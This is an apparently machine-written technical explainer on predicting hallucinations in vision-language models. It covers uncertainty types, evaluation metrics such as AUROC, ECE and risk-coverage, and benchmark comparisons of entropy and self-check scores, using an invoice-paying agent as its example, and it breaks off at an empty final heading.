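# Predicting when a multimodal AI model may hallucinate: uncertainty and self-assessment signals

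## Vision-language models, hallucination and uncertainty

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, answer questions about charts, copy figures out of scanned documents and operate software from screenshots. Sometimes the text contains things that the image does not support, such as an object that is not there, a wrong color or a misread number. Researchers call this hallucination. A hallucinated sentence usually reads as smoothly as a correct one, so much research looks for other signs of error, ideally an uncertainty score, which is a number that rises when an error is more likely. A confidence score falls when an error is more likely.

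How useful a warning is depends on how the answer is used. In a chat, a person reads the answer. An agent is a model that takes a series of actions, such as clicks, tool calls or movements, and sees their results, so it may act on the answer itself. For example, an agent in an accounts department might receive a photograph of a supplier's invoice for $1,240.00, read the total and pay it. If it misread the total as $7,240.00, it would pay that amount instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) represents the record of an agent's work, called its trajectory, as (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where s₀ is the starting state and each action a is followed by an observation o.

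### From photograph to text

Most vision-language models have three parts, described in *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026). A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers describing what the patch shows. A projection layer then maps these vectors into the space that the language model uses for words. The resulting vectors are called image tokens. The language model, or decoder, receives the image tokens and the tokens of the user's question (words or pieces of words) as a single sequence. It passes this sequence through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position. These vectors are called hidden states, and together they make up the model's internal states. With 40 layers and a sequence of 1,000 positions, the model computes 40,000 hidden states before the first word of the answer appears.

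Vision-language models differ in how they process images. The Qwen3-VL models from Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) merge each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one image token, and also add features from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three decoder layers. Most developers start with an encoder already trained for another purpose, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), but Kimi K3's developers train its encoder from scratch along with the rest of the model, and some models have no encoder. When Brown and colleagues trained the variants on the same data with the same total computing budget, the models without an encoder did worse on visual questions. Enlarging their decoders to make up for the missing parameters did not close the gap, which was widest on reading text and charts.

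Vision-language models find text hard to read partly because of limited image resolution. Brown and colleagues first trained on images of 224 × 224 pixels, which patches of 14 × 14 pixels divide into 256 tokens, then moved to 448 × 448 pixels and 1,024 tokens because text and charts need finer detail. Even the higher resolution is coarse for an invoice. When an A4 page is scaled to 448 pixels high, a ten-point digit is about four pixels tall, which leaves little detail to distinguish a 1 from a 7. Qwen3-VL accepts images at their native resolution and uses a variable number of tokens, which helps, but it cannot recover a digit that the camera didn't capture.

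The answer comes out one token at a time. At each step the decoder computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(next token = k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The scores depend on the image, the question and everything the model has written so far. The software then takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose that after the dollar sign the model gives 0.55 to "7" and 0.43 to "1", and the software takes the "7". The reader sees only the 7, and only someone with access to the probabilities can tell that "1" was a close second. Even they may miss it if they average over the whole answer, because the model may give each remaining digit a probability near 1 once it has written the 7, which would make the average high.

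### Which errors are hallucinations

*OmniHallu* (2026), a study of hallucination in text, images, video and audio, counts output as hallucinated if it contains any claim that contradicts the input or that the input does not support. This definition, which the study also applies to generated images, compares output only with the input. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of text-only models, uses the word more broadly. It separates faithfulness errors, which depart from the prompt or the context, from factuality errors, which conflict with facts about the world.

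Under the narrow definition, a model that correctly copies a wrong total printed by the supplier has not hallucinated, even though the payment is wrong. It has hallucinated if a coffee stain covers the total and it writes $1,240.00 anyway, even if that happens to be the right amount. Experiments seldom separate these cases, so many published results about hallucination are, strictly speaking, results about wrong answers. Kogilathota and colleagues, for instance, had another language model compare each answer with a reference answer, a method that will usually count a lucky guess as correct.

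Most classifications of hallucination start with objects, attributes and relations. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset that marks the individual hallucinated words, treats a nonexistent object as an object error, a "white shelf" that is not white as an attribute error, and a "mirror above the sink" that hangs elsewhere as a relation error. It adds a category for wrong descriptions of the whole scene, which, as *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) points out, do not fit the other three. For documents, the annotation guide in *IntroConformal* (2026) lists wrong amounts, wrong dates, nonexistent items, and mistaking the "Subtotal" for the "Total Amount". The last error is hard for any checker to catch because the number does appear on the page, but under another label.

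Errors can also be divided by whether the model misread the image or read it correctly and reasoned badly. In *Lost in Perception*, Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026) define perception as identifying what a diagram shows, how its parts are arranged and which principles it depicts, and reasoning as deriving an answer from these. They gave five models physics and geometry problems with the diagram, then replaced the diagram with a correct caption written by a person. With the caption, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61% of the physics problems it had failed with the image. The other four models solved only 7 to 19% of theirs, so most of their physics failures were not simply due to misreading the diagram. In geometry, all five models solved between 33 and 58% of the problems they had failed. These are older models, and a caption may help with more than perception, since the person writing it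 has already decided what matters in the picture. Still, the experiment shows that a wrong final answer is little guide to whether the error began in perception or reasoning.

Researchers also disagree about where perception ends and reasoning begins. *HalluScope* (2026) classifies a wrong spatial relation between two objects, such as the misplaced mirror, as a reasoning error because it requires a comparison, whereas Jaiswal and colleagues count spatial arrangement as part of perception.

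The two kinds of failure occur together on real receipts. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, collected 10,656 receipts and compared the errors of Gemini 3 Pro with those of a small Qwen model that they had trained for the task. The Qwen model confused digits such as 1 and 7 in invoice numbers, and left blank 849 fields that had a value. Gemini hallucinated 516 values, compared with Qwen's 248, including plausible invoice numbers for receipts that had none. When no total was visible, models sometimes added up the items themselves and got the sum wrong. They also occasionally changed the price of an item, or invented a tax line, to make the items match the total. Checking the arithmetic can miss these changes, because the altered values add up correctly.

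### Missing knowledge and unclear input

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input, and in the textbook account training cannot remove it. For example, a model trained on few German invoices may have epistemic uncertainty about whether "1.240" means 1.24 or 1,240. If glare from the flash covers the first digit, the uncertainty about that digit is aleatoric.

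The split has an exact form. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and for a whole family of models that fit the training data,

total entropy = average entropy of the individual models + disagreement between them

where "total entropy" means the entropy of their averaged prediction. The average on the right is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement (formally, the mutual information between the answer and the model's parameters) is the epistemic part. Suppose every model in the family gives even odds to 1 and 7. The total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. Now suppose half the models are certain of 1 and half are certain of 7. The averaged prediction is again even odds and the total is again one bit, but no single model has any doubt, so all of it is epistemic.

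A deployed model is a single member of that family, so there are no other models to compare it with. Lin and colleagues note that the formula then sets epistemic uncertainty to zero and counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even the part that comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Researchers can approximate the missing family, for example by training several versions of a model, but definitions of epistemic uncertainty also conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use a similar case of two models that are certain of opposite answers. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it means the number of models still considered possible, since only two remain. They also cite experiments in which estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the estimates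 measured nearly the same thing.

The textbook distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is even harder to apply to agents. Uncertainty caused by the glare is irreducible for a model that has one photograph and cannot act, but an agent can reduce it by asking for another photograph or looking up the purchase order. Following the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, Kirchhof and colleagues argue that uncertainty counts as epistemic while someone intends to keep investigating it and as aleatoric once they stop, so the label depends on a decision about what to investigate. They grant that the two terms remain useful, particularly for choosing training data, and ask only that people say what they mean by them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) responds to this criticism by separating uncertainty about what the user left out from uncertainty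 due to gaps in the model's knowledge.

For an agent, it seems more useful to ask what would resolve the uncertainty. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts uncertainty by whether it arises in the image, in the question or in a mismatch between them, because these call for different responses, such as retaking the picture, rephrasing the question or deferring to someone else. Lin and colleagues similarly match the problems agents face with responses. An ambiguous instruction calls for a question to the user, a gap in knowledge for a search or a handover, and an unreliable tool for a second query. A single score does not show which response is needed. It can indicate that something is wrong with the total, but the agent still has to work out whether to zoom in or to ask which of two amounts the supplier means.

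### Where a warning can be read

Kang and colleagues review evidence that language models tend to produce plausible falsehoods when they are uncertain, so measuring uncertainty might catch hallucinations. There are five main places to look for signs of uncertainty.

- **The model's words:** a user can ask the model to state its confidence, or to judge whether the answer it has just given is correct.
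- **Token probabilities:** low or widely spread probabilities suggest that other answers were close rivals.
- **Repeated answers:** if the model gives different totals when asked several times, at most one of them is right.
- **Altered inputs:** blurring, masking or removing the image shows whether the answer depends on it.
- **Internal states:** a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states, can estimate the risk of hallucination, in some designs before the model has written a word.

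Which signals a developer can use depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can send a model questions can collect its answers, repeat a question or alter an image, though each repetition requires another call. Using token probabilities or hidden states requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models often do not allow.

Most of these signals have trouble detecting confident mistakes. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a blue orange. Asked for its color, a model may answer "orange" with high confidence because oranges are orange in its training text. The token probabilities don't reveal the error, and a second answer will probably agree with the first. Altering the image is more likely to expose the mistake. If the model stays just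 as confident in its answer with the picture removed, the answer probably did not come from the picture.

### When the answer is a payment

Someone who photographs an invoice and asks a chatbot for the total usually still has the invoice and can check the answer, so a mistake causes brief confusion at most. When an agent pays the invoice itself, nobody checks the figure before the money is sent. By the time anyone notices a mistake, the payment has gone through, the ledger is wrong, and recovering the difference depends on the supplier's goodwill.

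Wrongly approving a value is much worse than sending a correct one for human review. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), by Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC, treats the first as a financial or compliance error and the second as a small loss of efficiency. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong payment costs $200 to put right and a review costs $4. The agent should then ask for a review whenever the chance of error exceeds 4/200, or 2%. A model that is right 97% of the time would be excellent for chat, but its 3% error rate is above that threshold. Without a way to tell which readings are likely to be wrong, it should not pay any invoice unsupervised.

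If a warning arrives before the transfer, the agent can enlarge the corner of the photograph that shows the total and read it again, ask for a better picture, compare the amount with the purchase order, or pass the invoice to a clerk. The savings come from the invoices that raise no warning and go straight through.

Jin and colleagues found that the models they tested gave signals too weak to let many fields skip human review. They tested two fairly small models, with reasoning switched off, on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. They measured how well stated confidence and agreement among five repeated readings each separated right values from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scored between 0.54 and 0.74. For many of the errors, the model returned the same wrong value every time, so agreement could not reveal them. With errors limited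 to 10% of the approved fields, at most 7% of all fields could be approved without review using these signals. Jin and colleagues then trained a small separate model on evidence from outside the answer, such as whether text-recognition software found the same value on the page, whether the value was where such a value normally appears, and whether a second vision-language model agreed. That raised the share to between 49 and 72%, depending on the documents. One wrong field in ten is far too many for payments, and at a limit of 5% the share fell to between 28 and 68%.

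## How a warning score is judged

A warning signal can do well on one measure and badly on another. Jin and colleagues tested signals that scored up to 0.74 for how well they separated right readings from wrong ones overall. At a fixed error limit, however, those signals allowed at most 7% of fields to skip human review. Researchers also use several other measures.

### Ten invoices, six read correctly

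Suppose a model reads the totals on ten invoices and gives a confidence for each. The table lists the readings from most to least confident. For each row, the last two columns show what happens if the system pays that invoice and all those above it, and sends the rest to a clerk.

| Invoice | Confidence | Reading | Share paid | Error rate among those paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | right | 10% | 0% |
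| B | 0.90 | right | 20% | 0% |
| C | 0.85 | right | 30% | 0% |
| D | 0.80 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| E | 0.75 | right | 50% | 20% |
| F | 0.70 | right | 60% | 17% |
| G | 0.60 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| H | 0.50 | right | 80% | 25% |
| I | 0.40 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| J | 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random wrong answer is scored as more uncertain than a random right one. Here, four wrong readings and six right ones make 24 pairs, and a pair is correctly ordered if the wrong reading has lower confidence. Invoice D has three correctly ordered pairs, because only A, B and C have higher confidence than D among the right readings. G has five, and I and J each have six. In total, 20 of the 24 pairs are correctly ordered, which gives an AUROC of 0.83.

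The last two columns give the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The system abstains on the rest, which here means handing the invoice to the clerk. Coverage at a risk budget is the largest coverage that keeps risk within a set limit. With a budget of 20%, the system can pay six invoices, but with a budget of 5% it has to stop after C because D is wrong.

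A single confident mistake can therefore greatly reduce coverage while lowering AUROC only slightly. If D had a confidence of 0.99, it would rank first, and no cut-off would meet a 5% or 10% error budget. Coverage would be zero, but AUROC would still be 0.71. This is how a signal with an AUROC of 0.74 can clear so few fields.

The prediction rejection ratio compares a score with the best and the most useless ways of choosing what to reject. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, define it as

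PRR = (area between the score's curve and random rejection) / (area between a perfect curve and random rejection)

where each curve plots the error rate among the remaining answers as the system rejects more of them. Random rejection leaves the error rate at 40% on average. Taking the mean of the table's last column as a stand-in for the area, the model's confidence gives 18.9%, and a perfect ranking, which rejects all four wrong readings first, gives 11.3%. The ratio is (40 − 18.9) / (40 − 11.3), or 0.74. A score no better than chance gets 0, and a negative value means that random rejection would have worked better.

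The ratio is largely independent of a model's accuracy, so it suits comparisons between models. Welch and colleagues also report the area under a generalized risk-coverage curve, which counts answers that are both accepted and wrong as a share of all questions. That measure reflects accuracy as well as ranking, so a model can improve on it by making fewer mistakes, even if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well.

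### Calibrated and useless

Everything so far depends only on the order of the answers. Halve every confidence in the table, and AUROC, coverage and the rejection ratio stay exactly the same. Calibration is about the numbers themselves: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE, which sorts answers into groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

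ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If we split the table into two halves of five rows, the top half has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.05. The bottom half has an average confidence of 0.50 and an accuracy of 0.40, a gap of 0.10. Averaging the two gaps gives an ECE of 0.075. Halving every confidence raises the ECE to 0.26.

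The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over all answers, without grouping them. The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a lower score is better. The Brier score for the table is 0.169, and invoice D alone contributes 0.064 of that.

If all ten confidences are replaced with 0.6, the model's overall accuracy, ECE falls to zero because there is only one group and its accuracy matches its confidence. But AUROC drops to 0.5, and since no invoice looks riskier than another, the system can only pay all ten or none. The Brier score worsens to 0.24. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes the same point with a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every day and is always calibrated.

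ECE does not measure hallucination either, although *Humanity's Last Exam*, the paper that introduced a difficult general test for AI models, suggests that it may indicate hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give two counterexamples in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has an ECE of zero, while a model that is always right and always states 0% confidence has the worst possible ECE.

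On real data, ECE can fail to distinguish uncertainty scores from a constant prediction. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty scores on twelve vision-language models. Most of the scores were not probabilities, so the researchers converted them using a small labeled sample. For each method, they sorted the sample answers into eight groups by score, gave each group its observed error rate, and adjusted the rates so that a higher score never meant a lower chance of error. After this recalibration, every method had an ECE between 0.11 and 0.13, while predicting one fixed error rate for every answer scored 0.11. The constant prediction did not reach zero because the models were right 85% of the time on one benchmark and 46% on another, so no single rate fitted both. The methods' Brier scores did differ,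 ranging from 0.19 to 0.22, against 0.23 for the constant.

Calibration still matters for setting thresholds. The invoice agent can apply its 2% threshold for requesting a review only if its confidence is a real probability. But miscalibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A developer with labeled examples can rescale the scores, as Seifi and colleagues did, but this kind of rescaling doesn't change their order, so it can't move invoice D below invoice H.

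### The most that a perfect score could do

Even a flawless score cannot make a weak model answer everything. Suppose a model answers N questions with accuracy a, and the risk budget is r. A perfect score puts all aN right answers first. The system accepts those, then adds w wrong ones until the budget runs out:

w / (aN + w) = r, so w = r·aN / (1 − r)

The number accepted is aN + w = aN / (1 − r), which makes the highest possible coverage

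a / (1 − r)

as long as a is below 1 − r. If the model is more accurate than that, it can answer every question. With 62% accuracy and a 20% budget, the ceiling is 0.62/0.80, or 77.5%. In the ten-invoice example it is 75%, and since nobody can pay half an invoice, seven is the most a perfect score could clear. The model's own confidence cleared six.

Seifi and colleagues, who derive this ceiling, found that the best method for each answer length reached between 52% and 76% of it. Confident mistakes accounted for the shortfall. The ceiling is even lower for payments, where very few errors are allowed. If at most 1% of its answers may be wrong, a model with 62% accuracy can answer at most 62.6% of questions, and it can only answer more by reading more accurately.

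Coverage at a risk budget is also a somewhat optimistic forecast, because it uses the best cut-off chosen after the wrong answers are known, while a deployed system needs its cut-off beforehand. Seifi and colleagues therefore added a test in which they chose one cut-off on up to 60 questions per benchmark, left it unchanged, and counted how often it flagged wrong answers and passed right ones. Small samples are also a problem at strict budgets. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 2%, a developer needs about 150 accepted invoices in a row without a mistake.

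### What the labels record

All these measures require labeled answers, and most studies label wrong answers rather than hallucinations. Seifi and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each answer with a reference. This comparison is nearly mechanical for multiple-choice questions. For long answers, "incorrect" covers invented details, omissions and overcautious refusals, and one false claim can make a whole response count as wrong. Seifi and colleagues therefore describe their results as error detection.

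A score that finds wrong answers may not find hallucinations. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores on three older text models. One of their four datasets is similar to the situation with images because people had marked every passage that the supplied documents contradicted or did not support, even if the passage was true. Across the four datasets, the link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak.

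Judges make mistakes as well. Random mistakes move every score's measured AUROC toward 0.5, the value for guessing. If half the answers are wrong and the judge mislabels one in ten at random, a perfect warning score would have a measured AUROC of 0.90. Systematic mistakes distort comparisons between scores more. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. This would raise or lower a score's measured AUROC depending on how the score varies with answer length.

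A script called CHAIR labels hallucinations in image captions. It searches a caption for object words from a fixed list and counts a hallucination when the word names something missing from the image's annotations. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) checked its counts on captions of 500 photographs. Of the 440 hallucinations CHAIR counted for Qwen3-VL-8B, 127 were errors. The script counted the color orange as the fruit, "seated" and "tied" as a seat and a tie, and the dog in "no dog" as a dog. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model whose captions are less than a third as long, 9 of 431 were errors.

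The miscounts reverse the comparison between Qwen and LLaVA. By the official count, 57.8% of Qwen's captions contained a hallucination, compared with 50.0% of LLaVA's. Without the miscounts, the figures are 46.0% and 49.4%. The miscounts also make Wang and Lai's method for removing hallucinated objects look less effective than it is. After they applied it at its strictest setting, 123 of the 137 hallucinated objects still counted in Qwen's captions were miscounts.

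Fixed word lists miss real hallucinations too. On a second benchmark, Wang and Lai checked only the objects on the official list and removed all the listed hallucinations that their blind judges had found. The model reworded some of them, and hallucinated objects outside the list rose from 153 to 210, so a score based only on the official list would have shown the improvement but not this increase.

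### Why a calibrated model can make things up

Calibration has a different role in Kalai and colleagues' theory of why text models hallucinate. These models first learn by predicting the next token in a huge body of text, which is called pretraining. Kalai and Vempala showed that pretraining pushes a model toward false statements even if all the text is true.

The argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample estimates how often the next fact will be new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. In this theory, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text. A calibrated model must therefore produce unfamiliar birthdays about as often as they appear in real text. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and only one of 365 dates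 is right for each person, so nearly all of them will be false.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and N is a billion, the two middle terms come to about 1%, so a calibrated model would give a false birthday at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues cite an empirical follow-up by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely confirms the relationship.

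Hallucinations of this kind should be among the easier ones to catch. A model that spreads its probability over hundreds of dates gives a low probability to the one it outputs, and will probably output a different one if asked again. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

The bound applies to calibrated models, and later stages of training can reduce hallucinations by sacrificing some calibration. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) nevertheless argues that fundamental limits guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Much of this disagreement is about what a model should be able to do. For example, a lookup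 table that answers a few hundred questions and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but most people would find it too limited to be useful.

It is less clear how much of this applies to images. The theory covers text models, and Kalai and colleagues tested their proposals only with text questions, though they mention that tokens can also represent images. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for hallucinations that contradict a supplied source, since a system could check its output against the source and discard the mistakes. An invoice is such a source, so the argument about birthdays gives little reason to expect a misread total. The argument better explains errors when a model fills in a supplier's address from memory. Kalai and colleagues also discuss errors caused by a poor representation, such as miscounting the letters in a word because the model receives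 tokens instead of letters. A vision encoder that loses the difference between a 1 and a 7 seems to fail in a similar way, but they do not test that case.

### Grading that rewards guessing

The second half of the theory explains why hallucinations persist after later training, and it applies to any test, with or without images. Suppose a right answer scores one point and anything else, including abstaining, scores zero. A guess with a chance p of being right then scores p points on average, so any guess that might be right has a higher average score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

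On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, answering 20.6% correctly against 16.0%. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% of the questions, against 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of them.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining costs nothing, a guess is worth making when

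p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L)

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 makes it worthwhile above 90%. Real users seldom state a confidence threshold, so questions without one are closer to everyday use.

Whether a warning signal looks helpful can depend on how answers are graded. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of the time answer each question twice and abstain if the answers conflicted. Under ordinary accuracy, this check lowered every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the check raised every model's score, with Gemini rising from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. For the invoice agent, where a mistake costs $200 and a review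 costs $4, the equivalent penalty is 49.

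## Benchmark comparisons of scores read from a model's answers

Token probabilities, repeated answers, and the model's judgement of its own answer all give uncertainty scores without any training or changes to the image. Seifi and colleagues compared scores of all three kinds, and other researchers have tested some of these scores on closed models.

### Token entropy and negative log-likelihood

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how unlikely the token that it actually wrote was:

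H = −Σ_v p(v) ln p(v)

NLL = −ln p(token written)

In the earlier invoice example, the model gave a probability of 0.55 to "7" and 0.43 to "1" after the dollar sign. If the remaining 0.02 goes to one other token, the entropy at that step is 0.77 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) and the NLL of the "7" is 0.60. To score a whole answer, researchers take the mean or the maximum over its tokens. If the answer has eight tokens and the entropy is zero at the other seven, the mean entropy is 0.10 and the maximum is 0.77.

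Both scores cost nothing extra if the software records the probabilities while it writes the answer. They depend heavily on the temperature T, a setting that divides the model's scores z before softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures give the most likely token more probability, so answers vary less between runs. At T = 0.1, the probabilities 0.55 and 0.43 become 0.92 and 0.08, and the entropy falls from 0.77 to 0.28. A split of 0.80 to 0.20 becomes practically 1 to 0, so its entropy falls from 0.50 to almost zero and no longer indicates doubt.

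### Asking the model about its own answer

Stated confidence is the easiest score to collect. Seifi and colleagues asked each model to give a number from 0 to 100% alongside its answer. For prompted abstention, they told the model to return "unknown" if it could not answer confidently, and counted any response containing that word as an abstention. Both methods use only the model's text and require no extra call. Abstention has only two values, so it cannot rank the answers the model gives.

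The self-check takes one more pass through the model. The prompt shows the question and the proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability of "true" as a share of the two options:

P(true) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model gives 0.54 to A and 0.36 to B, the self-check probability is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60, and the uncertainty score is 0.40. The method requires token probabilities because a model may write "true" for two answers, with a probability of 0.6 for one and 0.99 for the other. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced the method for text models in the 2022 paper *Language models (mostly) know what they know*, and Seifi and colleagues reused its prompt.

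### Comparing repeated answers

The remaining scores require several answers to the same question, sampled at a temperature high enough for them to differ. Suppose ten readings of the invoice give $1,240.00 six times, $7,240.00 three times and $1,740.00 once. Answer agreement is the fraction of answers that match the most common one, here 0.6.

Semantic entropy takes account of all the answers. It sorts them into groups that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups' shares:

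SE = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90 nats

If the four minority readings had all been $7,240.00, agreement would still be 0.6, but semantic entropy would fall to 0.67 because there would be only two different totals.

Totals are easy to group, but sentences can differ in wording and still give the same amount, as "The total is $1,240.00" and "The supplier is asking for $1,240.00" do. Semantic entropy therefore groups two answers together if each implies the other, and a second language model usually makes that judgement. Checking each pair of ten answers in both directions can take 90 further calls to the second model. The shares can be simple counts, as above, or the software can weight each answer by its token probabilities. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Farquhar and colleagues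 applied it to detecting hallucinations.

Kernel language entropy, which Alexander Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the groups with links of different strengths. The link W between two answers is the number of directions in which one implies the other: 0, 1 or 2. "The total is $1,240.00, due in June" implies "The total is $1,240.00", but not the other way round, so their link is 1. Semantic entropy would put them in separate groups, as if they disagreed. The links form a graph, whose Laplacian L is a matrix with each answer's total link strength on the diagonal and −W everywhere else. The score is the entropy of the eigenvalues λ of a second matrix, K:

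K = exp(−tL) / trace(exp(−tL))

KLE = −Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i

The parameter t controls how far similarity spreads through the graph. With two answers and t = 0.3, the value Seifi and colleagues used, the score is 0.69 if neither answer implies the other, 0.65 if only one implies the other, and 0.54 if each implies the other.

Kang and colleagues distinguish scores for a question from scores for a particular answer to it. Semantic entropy scores the question, so it is 0.90 whichever of the three totals the agent uses. Agreement scores each answer separately and would be 0.6 for $1,240.00 and 0.3 for $7,240.00.

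If the model misreads the total as $7,240.00 all ten times, agreement is 1 and semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1, or zero. Both scores are the best possible, yet the agent would overpay by $6,000. Neither formula checks the answers against the invoice, so these scores can only detect errors that vary between readings.

### Twelve models and five benchmarks

Seifi and colleagues tested these scores on twelve open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models had between 2 and 72 billion parameters and came from two generations each of the InternVL and Qwen-VL series. The questions from ScienceQA and MMMU were multiple-choice, while those from MM-Vet required short free-form answers. A sample of 200 questions from FSVQA required full sentences, and the LLaVA-Bench questions required long descriptions. The researchers ran the MM-Vet questions a second time, asking for detailed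 answers. They generated all the answers they scored at a temperature of 0.1.

The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones, averaged over the twelve models. It also gives the number of passes through the model, where 1 means generating only the answer.

| Score | Needs token probabilities | Cost | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted abstention | no | 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
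| Stated confidence | no | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Self-check probability | yes | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Maximum token entropy, T = 0.1 | yes | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Maximum token entropy, T = 1 | yes | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | no | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | no | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

On short answers, raising the temperature from T = 0.1 to T = 1 increased the AUROC of maximum token entropy from 0.62 to 0.75, which is within 0.01 of the best score and takes less than a fifth of the computation. The extra pass is necessary because the software cannot simply rescale the stored probabilities. At the higher temperature, the model may draw a different token, which changes the probabilities of every token after it.

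Token entropy works on short answers because one doubtful token can decide whether the answer is right. In a paragraph, many tokens are uncertain only because a sentence can be phrased in several ways. The repeated MM-Vet questions isolate this effect, since only the requested length changed and accuracy stayed at about 55%. With longer answers, the AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while that of the self-check rose from 0.63 to 0.73. Abstentions fell from 17% of answers to 3%.

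Semantic entropy has the opposite problem. On ScienceQA, ten samples fell into an average of 1.4 groups, so the models often gave the same choice every time, whether it was right or wrong. Free-form answers fell into five or six groups. Kernel language entropy did better than semantic entropy on free-form answers, probably because it uses degrees of similarity between answers, which are still informative when the answers are scattered over many groups. The variants VL-Uncertainty and VASE, which also alter the image, averaged 0.71 overall, the same as plain semantic entropy.

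Stated confidence was among the weakest scores. Of the confidences the software could read, 80.7% were at the maximum, so most answers were tied and the score could not rank them. In addition, 9.6% of all responses did not follow the requested format. Larger models did no better on either problem.

The self-check improved with model size. Its average AUROC was 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters, 0.71 for 7 or 8 billion, and 0.75 for 26 billion or more. Kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers from the largest models, the self-check scored 0.76 with 2 passes, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy with 11. Repeated sampling therefore seems hard to justify for a large open-weight model that writes long answers.

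### Choosing a score by answer length

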